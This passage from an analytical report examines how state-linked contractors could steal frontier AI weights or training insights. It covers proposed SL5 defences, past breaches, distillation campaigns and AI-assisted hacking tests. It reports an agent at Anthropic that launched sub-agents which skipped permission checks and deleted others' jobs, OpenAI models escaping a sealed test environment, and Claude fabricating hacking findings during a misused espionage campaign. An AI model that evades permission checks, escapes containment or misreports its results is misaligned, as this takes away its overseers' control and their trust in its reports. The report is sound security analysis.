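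Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive environments, which it says makes a large theft slower and easier to detect. It hasn't published the limit, so outsiders can't tell whether its defenders would have a day or several months to notice a theft.

### What would SL5 require?

A developer that wanted to stop the most capable states would have to change its buildings, its chips and the way its staff work. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the changes needed for this level of security, SL5, in the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dated March 2026. They belong to a non-profit task force whose technical group has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers. The draft focuses on changes that take years to arrange, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and switch it on within six months of deciding to.

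The developer would build, train and internally use its best models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves" within this network. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, with the limit depending on the size of the model. Transfers too large for this limit would have to be made on encrypted disks.

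The buildings would follow many of the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, such as those requiring shielding against stray radio signals and entrances that stop one person from following another in. Phones and other wireless devices would be banned. Only people who had passed the strictest of five levels of vetting could enter without an escort, and they would work in pairs.

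Chips are another obstacle, because a model has to be unencrypted while it runs, and somebody who controls the server may be able to read the weights from memory. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip and keep the rest of the server from accessing them. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. A new chip takes years to design, so developers would have to persuade chipmakers early to add these protections.

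The task force doubts that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and it acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably screen training data for hidden attacks. The enclaves may also make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because the machines would have to exchange far more data than the cap allows. This would be very expensive for developers that plan to train across several data centres.

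The design best suits a developer that keeps its most capable model for its own research, because the isolated network has no public-facing systems and so couldn't serve ordinary customers. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, whose model would be worth more used internally than sold.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers a different part of the problem, running a finished model for users. The proposed centres would divide their systems into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically limit data to one direction. The designers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components. RAND thinks such centres could be built now with proven technology. But they would have limited connections and fixed software, and few people could enter, so RAND recommends them for national security,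 emergency services and trial projects rather than general use.

Anthropic has begun to experiment with isolated networks. In May 2026, it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it doubted they would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and was running real workloads on it to measure how much productivity it would lose, but it had done less on physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments in the near future, which would be a real advance but still far from SL5.

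Anthropic may develop the model that thieves would most want well before it has the defences to protect it. The company thinks that AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Its target date for broadly improving its security is July 2027, and even then it aims to complete only a "strong majority" of the planned improvements. SL5 would come a year or more later.

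However, a developer concerned mainly about contractors doesn't need all of SL5. A contractor working with MSS officers would usually be part of an OC4 operation, which SL4 should mostly stop. Many of the expensive measures in the SL5 draft, such as shielding against radio signals, are meant to stop attackers with far greater resources.

### Have intruders reached the weights?

No known breach of a frontier developer has involved the theft of a leading model's weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, the New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

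That decision makes the clean record less reassuring. The critic of OpenAI's safety framework also complained that the company had previously declined to share security incidents. If a developer didn't disclose a more serious breach, outsiders might not learn of it for a year or more.

The best-documented recent case is from April 2026. Workers at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and says nobody accessed weights or customer data.

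The workers could use the model but not copy it. The two weeks are still a useful measure of how long unauthorised access can go unnoticed. In two weeks, an intruder who had reached the weights could have copied about 15 terabytes at 100 megabits a second, but only 14 gigabytes under a cap of one gigabyte a day.

In another incident at Anthropic, which involved no outside attacker, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and the company's automated monitoring covered none of them. Anthropic found out because one of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs, which a thief would take care not to do. The company has since added controls that would very probably have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover everything that happens on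 sensitive clusters.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI's account of the changes it made afterwards does not mention any loss of weights. But developers rely on similar barriers to contain untrusted software, including software that an intruder has taken over.

### The training delay and outside evaluators

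On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic did this mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

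Even after the work of the spring and summer, Anthropic didn't think its security was good enough for its next model. The six-week delay is long enough to remove accounts, close network connections and fix known flaws, but far too short to redesign a chip or vet hundreds of people. It is therefore unlikely to extend the company's defences to attacks by states.

The delay was also voluntary. Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that it would fall behind less careful rivals if it slowed down alone. It still slowed down alone in November, but it could decide differently next time.

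Outsiders may soon be able to check more of these claims. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Evaluators with that access could read the blacked-out caveats and judge whether they matter.

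Amodei also proposes legislation based on five principles, one of which is testing and auditing. If audits covered weight security, outsiders could compare it across developers, but he calls the proposal an early outline.

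## What have Chinese actors tried against AI developers, and are there easier routes?

No Chinese contractor has been publicly named as the attacker of a frontier AI developer, and no published case shows hackers from China looking for model weights. The clearest attempt from China to break into such a developer was a small phishing campaign in 2024, which apparently failed. But Chinese AI companies have copied some of the abilities of American models by sending them millions of questions, and an engineer at Google stole thousands of pages of secrets without hacking.

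### The phishing of OpenAI's staff

In May 2024 OpenAI received a tip that hackers had emailed malicious attachments to some of its employees' work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem. Anyone who opened the attachment would have seen a list of error messages while an implant called SugarGh0st installed itself in the background. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the company's existing defences stopped the emails before they reached any work inbox. OpenAI did not say what happened to the emails sent to personal accounts.

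Proofpoint, an email security company, had seen the same campaign. It counted fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected with one leading US AI organisation, which it did not name. The hackers used a free email account and a customised version of an old, widely available implant. They were interested in reaching "technical personnel", and Proofpoint thought they probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI. An implant on an engineer's computer could have been a first step towards stealing model weights, but neither company reported any sign that the hackers were trying to do so.

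The evidence linking the group to China is weak. OpenAI called it a "suspected China-based adversary", relying on a source it did not identify. Proofpoint had found traces of the Chinese language in the group's earlier campaigns and said it had no further evidence to strengthen the link. Neither named a company or a state agency.

The campaign looks like an OC2 operation, because one competent person could have run it in a few weeks. The same hackers had asked ChatGPT how to find systems still vulnerable to the 2021 Log4Shell flaw, which an elite team would not need to ask. OpenAI suffered a worse intrusion in 2023 but did not believe a foreign government was involved.

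### Hackers posing as an Anthropic employee

Another group used an AI developer's name to attack people outside the company. In February 2026 it wrote to an AI policy analyst at a US think tank, posing as a senior Anthropic employee who wanted comments on the military use of Claude, the company's AI model. From July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official, and as an economist who used to work at the State Department. It invited experts to join a fake AI policy committee or to help with a Senate report on export controls.

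Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) calls the group TA419 and describes it as aligned with China. Stan's *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (2026) reports that the evidence is the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. Proofpoint has not publicly linked the group to a company.

TA419's phishing was more capable than much of what i-Soon sold. Experts who replied to the first email received a link to a fake Microsoft login page, which passed their details on to Microsoft as they typed and kept the resulting logged-in session. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that a login code therefore gave no protection. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which resist such pages the same way hardware keys do.

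Fewer than ten people received the AI-themed emails. Proofpoint concluded that the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes policy, not to steal technology. That seems right, because a think-tank analyst has no access to weights. An analyst's mailbox might still reveal who does what at a developer, which could help with a later attack, but nobody has reported TA419 using one this way.

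A named contractor has run very similar campaigns. In July and August 2025, hackers whom Proofpoint calls TA415 targeted specialists in trade and US-China relations by posing as the US-China Business Council and as the chair of the House committee on China. SecurityWeek identifies TA415 as Chengdu 404, the company behind the long intrusions at software suppliers described above, and reports that it has ties to i-Soon.

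Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026) describes another China-linked group, Glitter Carp, which impersonates people to phish Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists. The group seems to only break into email accounts, and this narrow focus might reflect the terms of a contract. TA419 could be a contractor too, but its methods are too common to show who employs it.

### What did CrowdStrike count?

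CrowdStrike (2026) attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector from April 2025 to March 2026 to groups linked to China. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, so it benefits when technology companies worry about them.

The sector is much broader than AI. It includes computer hardware, IT services and consulting, semiconductors and software, according to TechInformed. CrowdStrike's public summaries don't include a separate figure for AI developers or the number of intrusions behind the percentage, so 58% could mean a few dozen or several thousand.

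CrowdStrike's other figures instead cover intrusions in which a person operates inside the network by hand. Criminals carried out 65% of these, and one North Korean group carried out 47% of the state-sponsored ones. Chinese groups therefore carried out at most about 19% of all hand-operated intrusions in the sector (53% of the remaining 35%).

CrowdStrike infers the link to AI, arguing that China wants technological self-sufficiency and that AI is therefore "likely" a high-value target. The headline of its press release makes a much stronger claim, that China "Steals AI Capabilities It Can’t Build", which the examples don't support. One group targeted mail systems in East and Southeast Asia that might carry government communications. Another tried to guess passwords at more than 340 organisations in several industries, a method that should achieve little against a developer that requires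 hardware keys.

A group that CrowdStrike calls Warp Panda is more worrying, because it repeatedly exploited flaws at North American technology companies and kept its access. CrowdStrike's summaries do not connect any of these groups with a named contractor or mention stolen weights.

### Distillation

Chinese AI companies can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. In distillation, a developer sends questions to one model and trains another on the answers. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model, but the leading US companies forbid rivals from distilling theirs.

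*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, describes several ways to use a stronger model to train a weaker one. The simplest is to have the stronger model write good solutions for the weaker one to imitate. A developer can also trick the stronger model into revealing its reasoning step by step, or use it to remove errors from training data. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts at difficult problems, so that training rewards the methods that work. Grading is especially valuable for tasks such as translating a large program into another programming language, because only a capable model can judge whether the result is right.

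In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), dates the campaigns to late 2024 or earlier. The six companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, using resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

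These are AI companies working for themselves, not contractors that the state pays to hack. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

Parts of the advisory are careless. It alleges that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. It also lists gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for free, among the models that Moonshot distilled. The main accusation does not depend on these details, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported campaigns by named Chinese companies, and Google had described similar activity without naming anyone.

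Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. An equal split would give each company roughly 8 to 21 times as much text as DeepSeek is thought to have used to train R1 on worked examples. CNAS exaggerates when it describes the difference as "orders of magnitude". Alibaba later sent Claude 151 million training queries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

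It is harder to tell how much the companies gained from distillation. A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, but outsiders have neither the models nor the data. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which are probably the easiest skills to distil. This could be because distillation helped, or because the companies concentrated on the most useful skills.

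CNAS argues that distillation must be worthwhile, because otherwise the companies would be making a remarkable mistake. Companies do make expensive mistakes, but six competitors have all kept distilling, which is fairly good evidence that it is worthwhile. The agencies make a stronger claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development, based mainly on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

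### An engineer inside Google

Linwei Ding worked at Google, so he did not need to break in. He joined as a software engineer in May 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began stealing three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about the chips and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. No published account of the case mentions model weights.

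Business Today (2026) reports that in 2023 Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large models, and that he applied to a Chinese government talent programme. Prosecutors saw this as espionage for China, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, although the judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

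Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received a sentence one day short of a year (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*).

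So the case is not good evidence of state espionage, and no contractor was involved. But it is alarming that such a disorganised thief stole so much from one of the world's largest technology companies. An intelligence officer could have told a recruit which files mattered and how to avoid attention.

Weights would have been harder to take in the same way, because many engineers need to read technical documents, while at Anthropic a second employee has to approve access to the weights. A recruit with that access could still be very dangerous, and Anthropic does not claim to be protected against sophisticated insiders.

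### Stealing the ideas behind a model

A rival might gain almost as much from knowing how a developer trains its models as from stealing their weights. RAND calls these techniques and design know-how "algorithmic insights". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors that could help someone steal them, six more than RAND's 2024 report lists for weights. This difference means little because one easy method matters more than several hard ones.

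Insights are harder to protect because they are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and the heads of many researchers. A thief may need only a few lines of code, a glimpse of a screen or a short conversation.

The limits on outgoing data that protect weights do almost nothing to protect emails and documents. A cap of one gigabyte a day would delay the theft of the weights for years, but an attacker could take a researcher's five-gigabyte mailbox in five days and send out a single memo with the day's ordinary traffic.

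Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving each person only the knowledge they need (compartmentalisation). They define five insight security levels to match RAND's five classes of attacker. The lowest two mostly extend good corporate practice, and the third adds controls against insiders and formal classification of secrets. Stopping highly capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel and remote work.

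Those measures would slow research, because researchers make progress partly by discussing half-finished ideas with colleagues. A company can secure its weights without much changing how most staff think and talk about their work, so frontier developers will probably secure their weights well before their ideas.

The six companies in the September advisory already have the engineers and computers to apply a stolen idea, so a contractor or state agency with good research notes could easily find a company to use them.

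### Which routes suit a contractor?

Research ideas are the best target for an ordinary contractor, because people write them down in emails and shared documents. The entries below are inferences from what contractors have done elsewhere, since no published case shows a contractor working against a frontier developer.

| Route | What the buyer gets | What an ordinary contractor could add |
|---|---|---|
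| Distillation | Some abilities of a model on public release | Very little, perhaps stolen accounts |
| Recruiting an insider | Whatever the insider can reach, possibly weights | Stolen email that helps officers choose whom to approach |
| Stealing research ideas | Methods for improving later models | Access to mailboxes, documents and chat accounts |
| Stealing weights by hacking | A complete working model | Perhaps a foothold in the network |

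At i-Soon's prices, the inboxes of 20 AI researchers would cost between $200,000 and $1.5 million, compared with the $10 million RAND assigns to a single OC4 operation. Researchers' accounts would no doubt cost more to break into than those of i-Soon's usual targets, but the customer would not need all 20.

Work accounts would be hard to phish at a developer that requires hardware keys. Contractors would have a better chance with employees' personal accounts, which the hackers who targeted OpenAI tried, or with the accounts of former colleagues and academic partners. A developer can forbid staff to discuss research outside its own systems, but it can't easily check whether they comply.

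The contractor would then have to find something valuable in the stolen emails. i-Soon's customers already had more email than they could process, and a hacker who is good at phishing may not recognise an important training method. Selling an idea without a buyer lined up is also awkward, because buyers want to see it before paying and may not need to pay once they have seen it. The work therefore suits a contractor whose customer knows what to look for and pays for each inbox.

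Recruiting an insider is mainly a job for intelligence officers, but stolen email could help them. A researcher's mailbox might reveal relatives in China, debts or a grievance against a manager. Contractors already steal email for security agencies, so they would need no new skills to do this.

Distillation gives contractors the least to do, because AI companies can buy access from resellers. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report, cites Anthropic's September statement that some Chinese AI labs had also used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, which let programs query a model. Labs could get stolen keys from a contractor or from any competent criminal.

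### Does distillation make weights less worth stealing?

For models that the public can already use, it probably does. When Anthropic released a new model during one of MiniMax's campaigns, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. No thief could count on obtaining the weights so quickly. Distillation also uses the model on American computers, while anyone who stole the weights would have to run it on their own computers, and Chinese companies are short of advanced chips.

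The agencies claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model, to train its Kimi-K3. If Moonshot could get enough of what it wanted this way, it had little reason to pay for a year-long intrusion. Faster progress by Chinese companies also makes a stolen American model go out of date sooner.

But a rival can distil a model only if it can query it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected users, and a developer may keep its strongest models for its own research. A rival that wants such a model's abilities before release has to steal the weights or use somebody with access, as the workers at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers did for two weeks.

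Stolen weights would also make distillation much more effective. The thief could generate as many answers as their computers allowed, read reasoning that the developer hides from customers, and avoid having to replace banned accounts. A company that depends on distillation might therefore value a stolen model even more.

An AI company mostly wants to improve its own models, and distillation helps with that. The MSS or the PLA might want to use an American model for hacking, and the version open to customers may refuse such requests. But better Chinese models could meet part of the state's demand. CNAS reports that a PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that uses DeepSeek's technology.

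Anthropic has acknowledged that demand for weights could rise if developers get better at stopping distillation. The three agencies advise developers to share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected distillers. The risk of theft would be greater if the weights are less secure than the developers' own documents suggest. Security assessments reportedly placed both OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

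The most attractive target for a thief is therefore probably an unreleased model. Such a model is also easier to defend, because the developer does not yet need copies on public-facing servers and can keep it in fewer places, with much tighter limits on outgoing data.

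## Does AI-assisted hacking make weak contractors dangerous?

i-Soon had perhaps a dozen people who could break into a network, and it could not write its own exploits. AI models can now do some of both jobs. If a contractor can rent or download a capable hacker for a few hundred dollars, the skill of its own staff matters less, and the many mediocre firms in the industry might start to perform like the few good ones. i-Soon's record, which ends in 2023, would then be a poor guide to what an ordinary contractor can do today.

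### What Chinese groups have done with AI so far

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude model against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, an operator spent two to ten minutes checking work that had taken Claude one to four hours. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means four or five, the hackers failed against about 85% of their targets.

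Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, but named no company or agency. It described the group as well-resourced, so the campaign isn't an example of AI making a weak firm strong. But the group relied mostly on free security tools, as i-Soon did, and i-Soon could have supplied the few hours of human work involved.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Someone had to check everything, which would have been a bigger problem for a weak firm than a strong one because it would have taken up the time of its few competent hackers. Today's models are much better at hacking than the Claude of September 2025, though they may still need checking.

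A more automated attack hit Taiwan's government in July 2026. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) relays an account by the Israeli security firm Dream, which says up to eight AI agents worked over four days. They mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records, the kind of data i-Soon sold. The link to China is only suspected. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had broken in but didn't say who was behind them.

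Lee also cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, which found that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled the volume of their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work. The finding doesn't show that the attacks got better, so it matters little to a well-defended developer.

In September 2026, Google reported that hackers linked to China were running AI inside cloud systems they had broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*). Running the AI on victims' computers gives the hackers computing power and makes the AI's activity harder for outsiders to see. The hackers could be contractors or government employees. This should worry AI developers because their clusters have a great deal of computing power, and one more AI model running there might not look strange.

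There is therefore little evidence that AI has already improved contractors in particular. Lee discusses one named contractor's group, QTFY, but human engineers designed its scanner years before anyone gave such work to AI agents.

AI-assisted attacks seem to be becoming more common. In early November, British officials had not yet seen attackers exploiting more flaws, even though software makers were finding and fixing them at record rates. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. So far, AI seems mostly to help attackers reach careless organisations faster, and i-Soon could already reach such organisations by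 hand.

### The Zero Energy test

Tests suggest that the best models can do much more than this. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave the network stronger security than its earlier ones and did not plant a way in.

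Progress has been very fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an easier network with a planted route, and the AI Security Institute reported that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. The times and costs in the table come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
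|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones (weakly defended) | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a 75% success rate would succeed in all 12 only about 3% of the time. At the median cost per run, the $10,000 budget RAND assumes for an OC2 operation would pay for about 60 runs.

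The test conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, and no security team monitored the network. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no logins, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they in effect started like an attacker who already had a foothold. The test therefore provides little evidence about getting in from outside, the first stage of a theft, and much more about moving through a network afterwards.

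Moving through a network is the skill i-Soon would have found hardest to buy. According to Thesis9, both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, testing their own hypotheses and building their own tools. This ability matters most against software that an AI developer wrote for itself, because the state has no ready-made exploit to give its contractors. A model that can do original research might be able to write one for a contractor that has nobody skilled enough to do it.

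The evidence on exploits is more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". In an apparently earlier test, the consultancy Booz Allen gave nine models a real flaw they had not seen before, in a large software library, and all nine scored zero, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. The best models can now probably find some of the exploits that i-Soon had to borrow, but they probably can't reliably find the rare ones that governments keep for themselves.

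### How a real developer differs

Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, which makes it a better stand-in for an AI developer than most test networks. But it is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users. An intruder would have many more ways into a developer's network, and much more to search before reaching the weights. Zero Energy follows many standard defensive practices but falls short of RAND's SL3.

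The biggest difference is that a developer has people watching for intruders. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of catching an intruder each hour. An intruder who needed 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would go unnoticed about 45% of the time, compared with 11% for one who needed GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours. So faster models may be harder to catch, unless working faster also makes them more conspicuous. At its peak, GTG-1002 had Claude send several requests a second, which no human could do and a good monitoring system should detect.

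The Zero Energy test did not measure stealth. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that future tests should probably include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. A perfect score without such defenders is weak evidence that an attacker would succeed on a monitored network.

AI also can't get data past a hardware limit any faster than a human could. A software limit is less secure because a model might bypass it, as OpenAI's models did with the barriers around their test environment.

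### Which models can a contractor get?

A contractor cannot simply buy GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers a version with fewer refusals only to approved security users, and monitors their use. Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview at first, and Axios reported that even CISA did not have access. But such restrictions can fail, as they did with the workers at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers.

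A contractor could more easily misuse an ordinary account, as GTG-1002 did by lying to Claude about its purpose. It could also buy access from one of the illegal resellers that British officials mention. But the company running the model can see what the hackers are doing. Anthropic spent ten days investigating GTG-1002, banning accounts as it found them and warning the victims. Using Claude to attack Anthropic would be especially foolish, because the plan would pass through Anthropic's computers.

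Hackers can avoid this problem by using Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download these models, remove their safeguards and run them privately, so no developer can ban the user. According to Lee, the companies behind Chinese models also do not report criminal misuse, which gives defenders less warning.

These models are only slightly weaker. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models from most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The newer models' safeguards were little obstacle. An attempt to hack a simulated network that cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

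GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the best open model at the time. On The Last Ones, a network with only about 20 machines and no active defenders, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. Since it couldn't finish even there, it could not have stolen weights from a frontier developer by itself. But it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after detecting GTG-1002. A contractor can therefore now download a model that is probably at least as good at hacking as the one GTG-1002 used, and keep using it after defenders notice the attack.

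A lag of four to seven months matters more when the best models are improving quickly. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the best open models could handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed models could. Newer closed models have since exceeded that trend, so the difference may be larger.

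GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026. If the lag between closed and open models stays the same, a contractor could download a model of similar hacking ability between January and April 2027. The institute warns against assuming the lag will hold, because its results do not show whether open models will repeat the big jumps that closed ones made in 2026. The lag was also longer on its simulated networks than on short tasks, and stealing weights is a long task. Even if open models take a year longer to match Astra, they would do so before developers could reach SL5, which is unlikely before 2028.

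A contractor might not have to wait for a public release, because a state agency could presumably ask Qihoo 360 to share access to its Mythos counterpart with the contractor.

### Do defenders gain as much?

Frontier developers get the best models first because they build them. OpenAI could have used GPT-6 Astra to search its own networks for weaknesses months before any attacker had a comparable model. A developer that did this thoroughly after every big advance would already have fixed many of the gaps that a contractor's weaker model could find later.

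Such searches are cheap. In an experiment by the AI Security Institute, a model found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user reach other users' workloads and data. Finding it cost less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of AI. The institute's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AI developers run many users' jobs on shared clusters, so they should look for this kind of flaw.

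Software makers are also fixing flaws much faster. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand in one month. This should reduce the stock of flaws that the Chinese state can share with contractors. But each patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, and an AI developer with thousands of machines may struggle to install so many updates promptly.

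Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks attackers will gain more from AI than defenders. He argues in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's server, but a defender's agent can do serious damage by shutting down the wrong system. At Anthropic, an agent has already deleted other people's jobs on a sensitive cluster. Most companies will therefore want a person to approve what a defensive agent does, which slows the response.

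Chismon's argument applies better to ordinary companies than to frontier developers, which have more money, better models and staff who know how to use them. The developers' suppliers are more like ordinary companies. OpenAI is spending $1 billion on access to its cyber tools for weaker defenders, including utilities, community banks and people who maintain open-source software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Safer open-source software would help AI developers, which use a lot of it, but a data-labelling company or a hardware shipper might get nothing from the programme.

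### What AI does not supply

An AI model can't walk into a data centre or plug in an employee's hardware key. It might help a contractor write to an engineer with debts, but an intelligence officer would still have to win the engineer's trust, arrange the payment and judge whether the recruit is working for the FBI. A developer that gives very few people access to its weights would make recruiting an insider hard, with or without AI.

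AI does make it somewhat easier for a weak contractor to be patient. An AI agent won't resign, as i-Soon's few experts could, and it costs almost nothing while idle. A contractor could leave one probing a developer's suppliers for a year, ready to exploit a new gap when it opens. But the hackers who broke into F5 reportedly did almost nothing for more than a year, and someone had to decide that the wait was worthwhile. GTG-1002's operators likewise decided themselves which stolen logins to use and what data to take, rather than leaving it to the AI. A firm as careless as i-Soon might make those decisions badly even with an excellent model.

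AI may make it easier for a better team to take over an intrusion that a weak contractor started. Claude kept detailed records of GTG-1002's intrusions, and Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams. In RAND's tests, one model saved time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress. A contractor's agent could break into a developer's supplier, write up what it found and leave the rest to the MSS.

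AI may also help weak contractors after a break-in by reading what they steal. GTG-1002 used Claude to sort stolen data by intelligence value, and a similar system might find a valuable training method in a researcher's inbox. This would make stealing research ideas more profitable for contractors.

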